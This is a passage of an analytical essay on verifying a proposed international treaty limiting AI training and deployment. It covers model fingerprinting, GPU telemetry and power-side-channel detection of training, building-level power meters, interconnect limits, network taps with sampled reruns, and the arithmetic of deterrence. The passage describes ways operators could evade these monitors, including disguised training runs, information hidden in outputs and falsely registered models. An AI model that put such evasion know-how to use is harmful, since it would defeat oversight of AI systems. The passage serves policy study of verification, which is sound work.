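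Those are good results for checking software licences, but enforcing a treaty requires fewer errors. If a thousand lawful descendants of listed models were in use, the test would fail to recognise 100 to 200 of them, and each could look like a covert model. The models in the study also had at most 4 billion weights, a fortieth of the 160-billion-weight model in the earlier example. *Stemma* (2026) describes another provenance test, which requires the parent model's probabilities for each possible next token. That test assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it, which a verifier can't assume about a state that is already breaking a treaty.

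Even a perfect provenance test shows only whether a model descends from a listed one, not how much it was trained afterwards. A violator could therefore train a listed model far beyond the MIRI draft's limit on further training, and the resulting banned model would still pass.

### Sellers who misname their models

Tests of grey-market resellers provide some evidence of how fingerprinting performs outside the laboratory. OpenAI, Google and other companies don't sell access to their models in every country, and these resellers sell it where the companies don't. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services, whose addresses appeared in the code behind 187 research papers. They tested 24 models from three of the services. Eleven failed the fingerprint check, and three more gave answers noticeably different from those of the official model.

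Ordinary tests also exposed some of the differences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. A customer who compared the two could have noticed the gap without fingerprinting.

Few customers of such resellers seem to have checked which model they were getting. Papers accepted at two major conferences in 2024 already relied on these resellers, but the first systematic audit appeared in 2026. The users were AI researchers, who are better equipped than most people to notice a wrong model. Customers of a covert service might be no more likely to check, so a verifier should plan to run the tests itself.

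It is also unclear how many of the eleven verdicts were correct, because nobody outside the resellers knows what was running. Zhang and colleagues count a mismatch as evidence of substitution only when the answers also fit another specific model, and even then they say it does not prove substitution. They add that a service that passes one day may later run a different model, since its operator can redirect requests at any time.

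A treaty violator would also differ from these sellers by passing off a new, powerful model as an ordinary one. A dishonest reseller has an incentive to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, and the cheap model is usually on the market, so a tester can compare the answers with that model's. With a violator, the tester might see that the answers don't fit the advertised model but would have no reference for the hidden one.

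### Models with no reference

The verifier can identify a listed model by finding one entry on the list that fits, but to show that a model is unlisted, it has to exclude every entry, in every configuration that its owner might lawfully use. If m is a listed model and c a configuration, including hidden instructions and any quantisation, the verifier has to show that the probability P(answers | m, c) is very small for all m and c. It can't show that the probability is zero, because models generate tokens partly at random.

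Yan and colleagues provide the most useful data on this problem. They removed the references for some of their 25 models and had the program reject any model whose answers did not fit any remaining reference well enough. Making the test stricter catches more unknown models but also wrongly rejects more known ones. The table shows the share of unknown models the program caught using 30 questions.

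| Models with a reference | 1% of known models wrongly rejected | 5% wrongly rejected | 10% wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.5% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| 15 | 83.3% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 20 | 79.7% | 89.9% | 94.5% |

Detection gets worse as the reference list gets longer, because an unknown model has more chances to resemble something on it. In the middle column, each additional reference lowers the chance of detection by about half a percent. If that continued, the program would catch 78% of unknown models with 50 references and 61% with 100. A real list could easily be that long, based on Scher and colleagues' count of models above the training threshold. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, and asking more questions might improve detection considerably.

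False alarms are the larger problem. Suppose a verifier uses the 20-reference version of the test, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, on a thousand public services, one of which runs a banned model. The verifier has a 90% chance of catching the banned model, but will also flag about 50 lawful services. Repeating the test will clear the services flagged by chance, but not those that have fine-tuned their model or given it unusual instructions, because they will look unfamiliar every time.

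Fine-tuning can cause both false alarms and missed detections. Yan and colleagues expect that their program may classify a fine-tuned version of a model as a different model if its preferences have changed enough, which would be a false alarm under a treaty. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) reports the opposite error for image generators. Its classifier was generally good at detecting unfamiliar generators, but it did worst on fine-tuned variants, which it confidently attributed to a known related generator. A covert model closely related to a listed one might escape detection in the same way. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a provider could deliberately tune a weaker model to copy another model's fingerprint, and a provider could presumably do the same with a stronger model.

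Correctly identifying a model as unlisted doesn't establish a breach, because the model may have come from a training run too small to need reporting. The verifier would also have to show that the model is too large to have come from such a run. Token timing gives a rough idea of a model's size, but only if the verifier knows which chips it runs on. The model's ability is probably a better guide. An unlisted model that solves problems no small model can solve would be hard to explain innocently, at least until training methods improve.

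A verifier could combine these tests. If a public service's answers fit no listed model, its model descends from none of them, and it performs far above what a small training run should produce, the verifier has reasonable grounds to ask the operator which model it is running. The treaty could then require the operator to show inspectors the model, so that the verifier relies less on the statistics. A rival using only national technical means can build up a suspicion with these tests but can't confirm it or rule it out.

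### Models that outsiders never use

If an organisation keeps a banned model for its own staff, a rival has no customers to question and no customer traffic to record. The 10,000 agents in the earlier example could all run inside one building. *Detecting Shadow AI* discusses ways for a company to find unauthorised agents on its own computers, for example by logging which programs contact a model. Such tools work only if the computers' owner cooperates, and in this case the owner is violating the treaty.

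Some internal models do contact the outside world, for example when agents look things up on websites. Yan and colleagues designed their questions to replace the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines. In their tests, all four agents answered without objecting, so a website could learn something about the model behind a visitor even if the visitor's operator never meant it to be tested. An intelligence service that ran popular websites, or had help from the people who run them, could look for visitors whose answers match no listed model.

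This is unlikely to work because of the volume of traffic. Yan and colleagues cite 6.6 billion requests from AI agents in a single month of 2026. If websites tested one request in a thousand and wrongly rejected 5% of listed models, they would produce 330,000 false alarms a month. They would also have to trace each visitor they flagged to its owner. The method might work better if a rival already suspected an organisation and tested only the agents visiting from that organisation's addresses.

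A model's text can also leak when a cyber unit uses the model to write software, because the unit leaves samples of the code on the computers it attacks. A rival could then check whether any listed model would have been likely to write that code. The rival would first have to establish that a model wrote it at all, and human editing weakens the evidence.

An agency that uses its model only to read intercepted documents on an internal network leaves none of these traces, so a rival would again have to rely on informants, spies and hacking.

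## Checking which models run in declared data centres

Because the MIRI draft lets existing models run, a violator could run a banned model on declared chips alongside lawful models. The 800 chips that run 10,000 agents in the earlier example would be less than 0.03% of the chips OpenAI and Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The violator would need no hidden building, secret purchases or new power line, and the site would look the same from orbit.

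National technical means other than spying can't show which model the chips are running. The verifier has to install instruments on site or get data from the owner, and the owner has to agree to either. A treaty can make that agreement a condition of running the chips, as the MIRI draft does.

The verifier may want to know whether anyone is training a model at the site, or which model the site is running. Most of the published experiments deal only with training. A violator who trained the banned model somewhere else and only runs it at the site would pass even a perfect test for training.

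### Detecting training among inference

A test for training is still useful because it keeps a violator from using declared chips to build the next banned model. Chips adjust a model's weights and exchange the adjustments only during training, so training leaves different patterns in power use and network traffic than running a model does.

The cheapest way to check what a chip is running is to read its own sensors. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100, already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and built a program to distinguish AI training from other work. The program was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training runs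 and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the detector. They tested it on each of 20 families of disguise without letting it learn from that family first. Accuracy averaged about 92%, but it fell below 90% on five families and to 43% on the hardest. The detector did best on training that used several GPUs together, which is the kind that matters most for a treaty. It caught at least 99.6% of that training, although the largest of these runs used only eight GPUs.

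At a site with 100,000 chips, a 3.1% error rate would mean about 3,100 wrongly flagged chips at any moment. The verifier could dismiss most of these by looking for large groups of connected chips that all appear to be training at once. A harder problem is that the readings pass through software the owner controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chips have some protection against tampering, without which the owner could report false numbers.

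A verifier can avoid relying on the owner's software by using its own probe. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of it running 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power caused by adjusting the weights.

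They also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69%. The program caught three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48 to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to 98% or more, but they wrote that rule knowing what the fourth disguise was, so it may do worse against a new one.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a program that learns what a chip's declared work looks like and flags anything else, so the verifier doesn't have to anticipate how someone might cheat. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training mixed into inference, typically within three seconds.

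The test produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if each of 100,000 chips raised false alarms that often, the verifier would get about 11,000 an hour. The test model also had only 168 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the 160-billion-weight model in the earlier example.

The method depends on inspectors recording the chip while it does only the declared work. If the owner trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Kimpson suggests running some known training to check that the monitor raises an alarm. In his tests, this exposed one faulty recording but missed another, in which a small amount of training had slipped into the data used to set the alarm threshold. Inspectors would therefore have to be sure what the chip was doing while they recorded it, which is close to the problem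 they wanted the monitor to solve.

### One meter for the whole building

Fitting a probe to every chip in a large site would be a lot of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one meter on the building's power supply could detect training instead. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this about once a second. Every chip waits for the slowest, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at random.

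The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. In simulations, such a test caught 98% of training runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% with a moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving frequency. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames and looks for the path through them with the highest score:

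V = (1/36) × [sum of L(k, j) over all frames − number of frequency steps the path moves]

Here L(k, j) measures how far frequency k stands out from the rest in frame j. A real rhythm scores high because it is strong in every frame and its frequency changes slowly. Random fluctuations can be strong too, but following them from frame to frame takes many steps between frequencies, which lowers the score.

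This method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Only one of eight ways to hide a training run worked. Its strongest form escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the verifier still caught at least 87% of these runs over a whole day. At that setting, the false-alarm rate was 0.1% per day-long observation, which would mean one false alarm every two days across the roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts.

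In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model. A thousand H100s could reach the MIRI draft's upper threshold in 23 days, but they would need 44 to 84 days to train an equivalent model with the disguise, and the run would have to escape notice throughout. It's unclear how much the extra days would help the verifier, since a disguise that works one day may well work the next.

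All these results come from simulated power data. The simulated site devoted 90% of its AI power to one job, which makes a large run easier to see than in a building shared by many users. The meter detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle would set it off. Data-centre and grid operators already want to smooth out these power swings for engineering reasons, so an honest owner might weaken the signal without meaning to hide anything.

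### Limiting traffic between machines

A verifier can also try to make large training runs impractical. When many copies of a model train together, each has to share its adjustments to all the weights, whereas copies that serve users don't need to communicate at all. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) illustrates the difference with DeepSeek-R1. The model has 671 billion weights at two bytes each, so every machine sends about 1.3 terabytes per training step and receives as much. With a step every ten seconds, the data sent and received add up to about 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips that serves the same model to users needs to send only about 1.4 megabytes per second.

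They built a small version with four GPUs in two machines. Training sent 1 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while text inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second, so a limit of 1 megabyte per second would stop training and hardly affect text inference. Image generation came closest to the limit, at about 700 kilobytes per second. A published low-communication training method reduced the total data sent from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its traffic was still easy to recognise.

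Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that this would take a couple of person-weeks to set up, but they say the owner could easily falsify reports from their software-only version. A limit between groups of chips also doesn't prevent training inside a group. At half their rated speed, 72 H100s could reach the upper threshold in just under eleven months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also point out that the method can't show which of two models is running.

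### Recording traffic and rerunning samples

The verifier can check whether a declared model produced an answer by giving that model the same input and comparing the results. But the inputs, answers and weights are all confidential, so the most developed proposals use hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can realistically reconstruct the file from its hash or make a different file with the same hash.

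Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for MIRI, sets out how such a system could work. With a list of permitted models, it would go like this:

1. Before running a model, the owner gives the verifier a hash of its weights and software.
2. Devices called network taps, fitted to every cable into and out of the data centre, calculate a hash of each piece of traffic. The verifier gets the hashes and the owner keeps the traffic itself.
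3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and the owner has to produce the matching records. If the owner has changed a record, its hash no longer fits.
4. The records go into a sealed computer room with no outside connection, where machines that the verifier trusts rerun the declared model on the recorded inputs.
5. The room releases only a result that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the answers matched.

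*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes taps designed so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Passive splitters in the optical fibre send both sides the same light, so the owner can check that the verifier receives only hashes. The taps also rewrite details, such as packet timing, that could hide a message.

The verifier needs few samples. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 samples, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand. Suppose a violator runs the banned model on 800 of a site's 100,000 chips, and that model's answers make up 0.8% of the traffic. About 370 samples would give the verifier a 95% chance of catching the violator, however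 much traffic the site handles.

That calculation assumes that the answers leave the building. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps on the outside cables only make it difficult to get a hidden job's results out, and don't prevent the job from running. So the system also needs guards and inspectors who control which people and devices leave the site.

### How reliably a rerun identifies the model

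Rerunning the same model on the same input doesn't always give the same answer. Chips round decimal numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order changes with how many requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model was run 1,000 times on the same question and produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the likeliest token.

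Their solution is to control the randomness and measure what remains. For each token, the model gives every candidate a score, the software adds a random number to each score, and the candidate with the highest total wins. If the verifier knows the seed (the starting value from which the software generates its random numbers), it can recalculate the totals and compare:

gap = highest total in the rerun − total of the token that the owner reported

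If the data centre ran the declared model, more than 98% of tokens match exactly when the verifier reruns it, and the gap for those tokens is zero. When rounding changes which token is chosen, the two candidates usually had nearly equal scores, so the gap is small. A different model would often produce tokens with a large gap. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

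Karvonen and colleagues tested this on changes that are harder to spot than a switch to another model. With 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version whose weights had been compressed to four bits each. The test was less sensitive on mixed hardware. When a 30-billion-weight model ran on two types of chip, a small change in the randomness setting was difficult to detect. The verifier can also rerun an answer three to five times faster than the server generated it, because it already has the whole answer and can process the tokens in parallel.

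A hostile owner might exploit the remaining uncertainty to hide information in answers that still pass. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much information could be hidden this way, with the aim of stopping thieves from smuggling a model's weights out of a server. On the 30-billion-weight model, its method limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic. A thief who could otherwise steal a one-terabyte model in one day would then need more than 200 days.

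This is a strong result against theft, but a violator who only wants a model's answers needs to move far less data. The 500-chip service in the earlier example sends out 1.2 megabytes of text per second, and 0.5% of that is about 130 million tokens a day. Nobody could run a commercial service that way, but an intelligence agency that only needs the model's conclusions might manage. Rerunning samples is therefore a much better check on sales than on internal use.

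The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Rinberg and colleagues put it below 1% in their abstract and at 0.01% in the body of the paper. Cankaya expects the system to check millions of jobs a day. If the rate applies to each job, a million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at 1%, or about 100 at 0.01%.

Engineers may be able to eliminate the rounding problem. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes inference with whole numbers, which gives exactly the same result on every machine, so a verifier could compare hashes of the results. So far this has been demonstrated only on machines that are run honestly, and nobody has yet worked out a full protocol for dealing with a dishonest operator.

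### What a match and a mismatch prove

A mismatch means something other than the declared model and settings produced the answer. The cause could be a banned model, but also a software bug or a faulty chip. Such errors happen in ordinary services. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made the model answer English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. They also report that some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 matched its reference version only 61 to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how it used software tools.

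Cankaya therefore wants both sides to test the system in advance, so they learn which false alarms are typical, and to agree on steps that reveal more and more information until the cause of a mismatch is clear. Without such steps, a violator could blame every mismatch on a technical fault, or a nervous rival could treat every fault as cheating.

A match shows that the file on the list produced the answer, but not that the owner trained that file lawfully. A violator could register the banned model under a false description, and every sample would then match.

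The verifier could use the sealed room to check how many weights a model has, but couldn't tell from that number how much training the model had. If the 160-billion-weight model in the earlier example had trained on 1 trillion tokens instead of 3.2 trillion, it would have used 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the MIRI draft's upper threshold. To tell the two versions apart, the verifier would have to examine the training records or test what the model can do.

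Owners could also claim that a model predates the treaty. Negotiators can prevent this by requiring owners to submit the hashes of all existing models on the day the treaty takes effect, since nobody can supply the hash of a model that doesn't exist yet. New models would then need training records from a monitored site, and a covertly trained model would have none.

### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

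In reinforcement learning, most of the computing can be inference, in which the model writes answers that software then scores. The chips doing this work show no training rhythm and exchange little data, so they could pass the tests described above. Adjusting the weights takes far fewer chips, and a violator might do it at an undeclared site.

A ban on training at declared data centres could therefore fail even if every chip there ran only inference. Suppose a country has 95% of its chips in declared sites and 5% in hidden ones. Searching for hidden sites limits the country's covert training to 5% of its capacity only if the declared chips can't contribute to that training.

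Any one of three measures would probably prevent this with present training methods. The thresholds in the table are rough estimates, and no prototype published so far reaches them.

| Measure | What it would have to achieve | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Account for the chips' capacity, to show that declared work fills it | More than 95% | No convincing demonstration |
| Erase the chips' memory, to remove anything undeclared | Every few minutes | About a day for one rack |
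| Limit hidden information in the answers | Less than 0.01% of traffic | Less than 0.5% |

Capacity is hard to account for because a chip running inference at 10% of its rated speed may be fully occupied or may have room for another job. The figure for erasing memory comes from a first test by Amodo Design, an engineering company. The test apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage in the rack untouched. The amount of hidden information would have to fall by another factor of 50, which exact whole-number arithmetic might achieve if it works against dishonest owners.

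Even if the three measures worked, better training algorithms could undermine them. The measures assume that training needs to move much more data than inference does, and a violator with capable researchers, human or AI, might find training methods that move less.

Catching someone who only runs a finished model may be easier. Suppose each machine can receive 1 megabyte per second and has to load its own copy of the banned model. At one byte per weight, the 160-billion-weight model would take about 44 hours to load, so erasing the memory once a day would stop it from running. A distilled model a tenth of that size would load in under five hours and could run for most of the day. Listed models would need a faster route, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending them through a server that the verifier trusts, which would first check the weights. Erasing would also have to take much less than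 a day to leave the site time for other work.

### Readiness and secrets

Every method gives the verifier some information, and a rival's inspectors may want more than the treaty entitles them to. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which other researchers used physical side channels to recover a model's design, its weights and even the text users had typed. An owner might reasonably refuse to let a rival use the power probe, which records every chip's power supply thousands of times a second, though it might accept a slow meter at the gate.

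| Method | Can it identify the model? | How ready it is | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | No | Works on nine GPU models, but owners can falsify it | Activity levels, no weights or text |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Not shown | Tested on one chip in a laboratory | Possibly the model's design and more |
| Power meter for the building | No | Simulated only | How busy the site is |
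| Limit on traffic between machines | No | Four-GPU prototype, easy to falsify | Volume of traffic |
| Taps and reruns | Yes, if it is on the list | Software for reruns exists; the full system is a design | Little if the sealed room holds, nearly everything if it leaks |
| Signed reports from the chip | In principle | Needs more research | Little, if both sides trust the chip |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes | Far too slow for routine use | Almost nothing |

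With signed reports, the chip itself would confirm which software it was running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says Nvidia's H100 is currently the most relevant product because the protected area is on the AI chip itself, but that the technology still needs research before governments could rely on it. Cankaya doubts that rival states would rely on it at all, because a chip company probably couldn't resist pressure from its own government.

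A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it, and would remove the need for a sealed room. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds to prove each token from a model with 7 billion weights, so a 2,000-token answer would take two months. But a verifier would need proofs for only a tiny random sample of answers, so the method could become practical well before it is fast enough to prove every one.

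Taps and reruns come closest to what a list rule needs. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can add to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration tap would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A state could easily afford that, but the estimate doesn't cover a system that has withstood attack by a rival government.

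The owner would also have to store everything the hashes cover. Cankaya and colleagues note that chatbot services typically wrap each token in about 200 bytes of other data. At that rate, the 500-chip service would have to keep more than 5 terabytes a day, or 2 petabytes a year, including every answer it had given. Spies would have reason to target this archive even if the verifier followed the rules.

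Companies might accept this as a condition of operating. But an intelligence agency would have to keep a record of its secret questions and send random samples of them into a room that contains its rival's machines. Governments would probably demand an exemption for data centres that handle intelligence work, and a violator could then run the banned model there.

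## Judging whether detection comes soon enough to deter

A penalty for running a banned model deters only if the violator expects a rival to find the model, prove the breach and respond before the violator gets what it wants. Proving a breach is hard because most suspicious-looking sites will be lawful.

### How many flagged sites are guilty

Scher and Thiergart mention roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts. If two of them broke the treaty, and a rival's detection method flagged 80% of illicit sites and 5% of lawful ones, it would flag on average 1.6 illicit sites and 24.9 lawful ones. Only about 6% of the flagged sites would be illicit.

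The 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate are assumptions, since nobody has published such rates for a search of a whole country. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more than raising the detection rate. Detecting every illicit site would raise the share of flagged sites that are illicit to only 7%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 24%.

A second method can help a great deal, because each alarm multiplies the odds of guilt:

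odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of illicit sites flagged ÷ share of lawful sites flagged)

Here the odds start at 2 to 498, and each alarm multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.05, or 16. The table applies if the rival acts only on sites that every method flags and the methods err independently. The last column repeats the calculation for 10,000 candidate sites, the number used earlier for data centres above 1 megawatt.

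| Methods that flag the site | Illicit sites caught | Lawful sites flagged, of 498 | Guilty share, 500 sites | Guilty share, 10,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 25 | 6% | 0.3% |
| Two | 64% | 1.2 | 51% | 5% |
| Three | 51% | 0.06 | 94% | 45% |

By the third method, the rival misses half of the violators. Wasil and colleagues hope that several imperfect methods will each catch what the others miss, but that requires a different rule, under which the rival follows up any site that at least one method flags. With two methods, this rule catches 96% of illicit sites but also flags 49 lawful ones, so only 4% of the flagged sites are illicit. Two methods can therefore reduce either missed violators or false accusations, but they can't reduce both by much.

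The methods' errors also need to have different causes. Infrared images and electricity data both respond to energy use, so a factory that sets off one will probably set off the other. If the second method flagged half of the lawful sites that the first had flagged, the share of flagged sites that are guilty would rise to 9% instead of 51%. An informant or a record of chip purchases would add more, because lawful factories that use a lot of energy, such as kilns, don't buy AI chips.

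A rival who punished owners based on a single alarm would punish about 25 lawful owners along with one or two violators. This would be unfair and would also weaken deterrence. The added risk of punishment discourages violations, so owners who might be punished anyway have less reason to comply.

### Three inspections or seven

An on-site inspection can confirm a suspicion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds challenge inspections in six. Two of the eight include no way to search for hidden sites. One of those two still relies on challenge inspections, so it is unclear how its inspectors would know where to go. Baker and colleagues suggest combining inspections of suspect sites with open sources such as news reports and social media posts.

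Disagreement over the number of inspections has at least helped prevent an agreement before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

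The following estimates for the 500 sites above assume that inspectors choose at random from the flagged sites and always recognise an illicit site once they are inside. If the rival has one detection method, three visits give it about a 17% chance of finding at least one of the two illicit sites, and seven visits give it 38%. If a second independent method has shortened the list, three visits give it about an 84% chance, so adding the second method helps much more than adding four visits.

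But a government cannot calculate whether 38% is enough. Someone who thinks one hidden site could end in human extinction will reject even 84%, while someone who compares the treaty with having no treaty might accept 38%. Daley argues that the numbers three and seven were both political judgements of this kind, and that neither came from a technical expert.

Daley takes an example of such arguments from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, so a cheat might hide a test that way. The effect was real, but whether it could hide a test depended on the geology, the digging, and other traces that might reveal the test. Opponents of a test ban assumed that everything would go well for the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects opponents of a compute treaty to treat every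 conceivable evasion as proof that the treaty can't be verified.

That is a fair warning about some of the pessimism in this field, though supporters can just as easily dismiss a real gap. Daley proposes that the rivals test verification methods together before they take positions, using agreed assumptions about cheating and publishing ranges of uncertainty. Scientists did this for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades, and Daley accepts that AI won't allow that much time.

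Governments may also hesitate to use the inspections they have negotiated. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a challenge inspection of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, but according to Scher no member has ever requested one. The reason is unclear. The right may have deterred violators, or the consequences of accusing another government may be too serious.

If a government waits until the evidence is beyond dispute, a violator can divert a lot of compute first. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much China could divert if it began a year before a treaty took effect. According to a reader who quotes the result in the comments on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The median is about 1.5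 million H100-equivalents, nearly 1,900 times the 800 chips that run 10,000 agents. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The estimate also counts only unambiguous evidence, and American intelligence might strongly suspect a diversion of that size long before it could prove one.

### What a seller stands to lose

Suppose a rival has the same chance, h, of finding and stopping a covert service in any given month. The service earns g a month after an initial outlay of C. It is certain to operate in the first month, has a chance of 1 − h of reaching the second, (1 − h)² of reaching the third, and so on. Before any penalty, its expected payoff is:

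g + g(1 − h) + g(1 − h)² + … − C = g/h − C

For the 500-chip service that charges $2 per million tokens, g is about $1.64 million and C is $30 million. If h is 5%, the service lasts 20 months on average and earns $32.8 million, for a profit of about $3 million. A fine slightly larger than that profit would make the service lose money.

In practice, the seller might be deterred even without a fine. Interest of 1% a month on the initial outlay would turn the profit into a loss of about $2.4 million. Renting out the same chips lawfully would bring in about $1 million a month at the October price, and that income wouldn't stop after 20 months.

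But the result is very sensitive to h and g, and nobody has estimated h for a real service. The table gives the expected payoff before any penalty, so a positive figure is also the smallest penalty that would deter. The last column uses Patel's hypothetical $250,000 a year per chip.

| Monthly chance of detection | Average life | Selling at $2 per million tokens | Selling at $8.30 | Own use at $250,000 per chip a year |
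|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 years | $134 million | $651 million | $1 billion |
| 5% | 20 months | $3 million | $106 million | $178 million |
| 10% | 10 months | −$14 million | $38 million | $74 million |
| 20% | 5 months | −$22 million | $4 million | $22 million |

The top row is too generous, because the chips would be obsolete well before eight years had passed. But a company that could charge $8.30 would need a penalty of over $100 million at a 5% monthly risk, which is more than three times its investment, and it might not have that much money to lose. Scher points out that penalties could include prison. His guess, which he calls speculative, is that criminal law and the loss of investors would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its level before the treaty.

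Under the formula, a seller also has a reason to stay small. Suppose every chip adds the same monthly income and the same monthly risk of detection. A service with twice as many chips earns twice as much per month but lasts half as long, so g/h stays at $32.8 million while the outlay doubles. The seller expects to lose $27 million at 1,000 chips but to make $18 million at 250, if halving the chips really does halve the outlay. On these assumptions, the threat of detection would lead sellers to run smaller covert services rather than deter them entirely.

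The closest real test is AI chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. Indictments and news reports provide evidence for nearly 300,000. Outsiders may therefore have eventually found traces of almost half the trade, but by then many of the chips had presumably reached their buyers. The smugglers either thought they were unlikely to be punished or thought the profits were worth the risk.

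### When the violator is a state

The figure of $1.64 million a month is irrelevant to a state. If a state values a secret model at $1 billion a month and faces a 5% monthly risk of detection, its expected gain is $20 billion, and the $30 million outlay is negligible. A treaty court is unlikely to collect a $20 billion fine from a great power.

The time a state needs is a better guide to whether detection can deter it. Suppose it gets everything it wants, G, if the model runs undetected for T months, and suffers a loss, L, if a rival catches it sooner. The rule given earlier for a government that weighs the odds then becomes:

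L/G must be greater than (1 − h)^T ÷ [1 − (1 − h)^T]

| Months the state needs | Chance of succeeding, h = 5% | Loss needed to deter, h = 5% | Chance of succeeding, h = 20% | Loss needed to deter, h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 19 times the gain | 80% | 4 times the gain |
| 6 | 74% | 2.8 times | 26% | 0.4 times |
| 12 | 54% | 1.2 times | 7% | 0.07 times |
| 24 | 29% | 0.4 times | 0.5% | 0.005 times |

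Even if a rival has only a 5% chance each month of detecting a covert deployment, it is fairly easy to deter a state that must keep its model deployed for two years to get what it wants. If the state needs only a month, deterring it is nearly impossible unless the loss from being caught would be ruinous.

Researchers have said little about how large L would be. Wasil and colleagues leave responses to violations for future work, and Koopmanschap and Barten deal only with technical feasibility. Daley mentions more intrusive inspections and the suspension of market access. These would hurt a country that wanted a modest advantage, but a government that expected a decisive military lead might be willing to accept them. Such a lead could also let it resist the penalty, so a larger G may mean a smaller L.

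Wasil and colleagues say that verification should give warning early, before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, and reliably, so that the verifier would very probably notice a violation. A 5% monthly chance of detection is reliable only over several years, and whether that is early enough depends on what the violating state wants.

Daley thinks an agreement to monitor large training runs is most plausible when neither side expects a small temporary lead to become permanent. In that case G is modest, and the threat of losing market access might be enough to deter cheating. If one side came to believe that a short lead would become permanent, it would lose its reasons to sign the agreement and to comply with it.

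### Harm from a few copies

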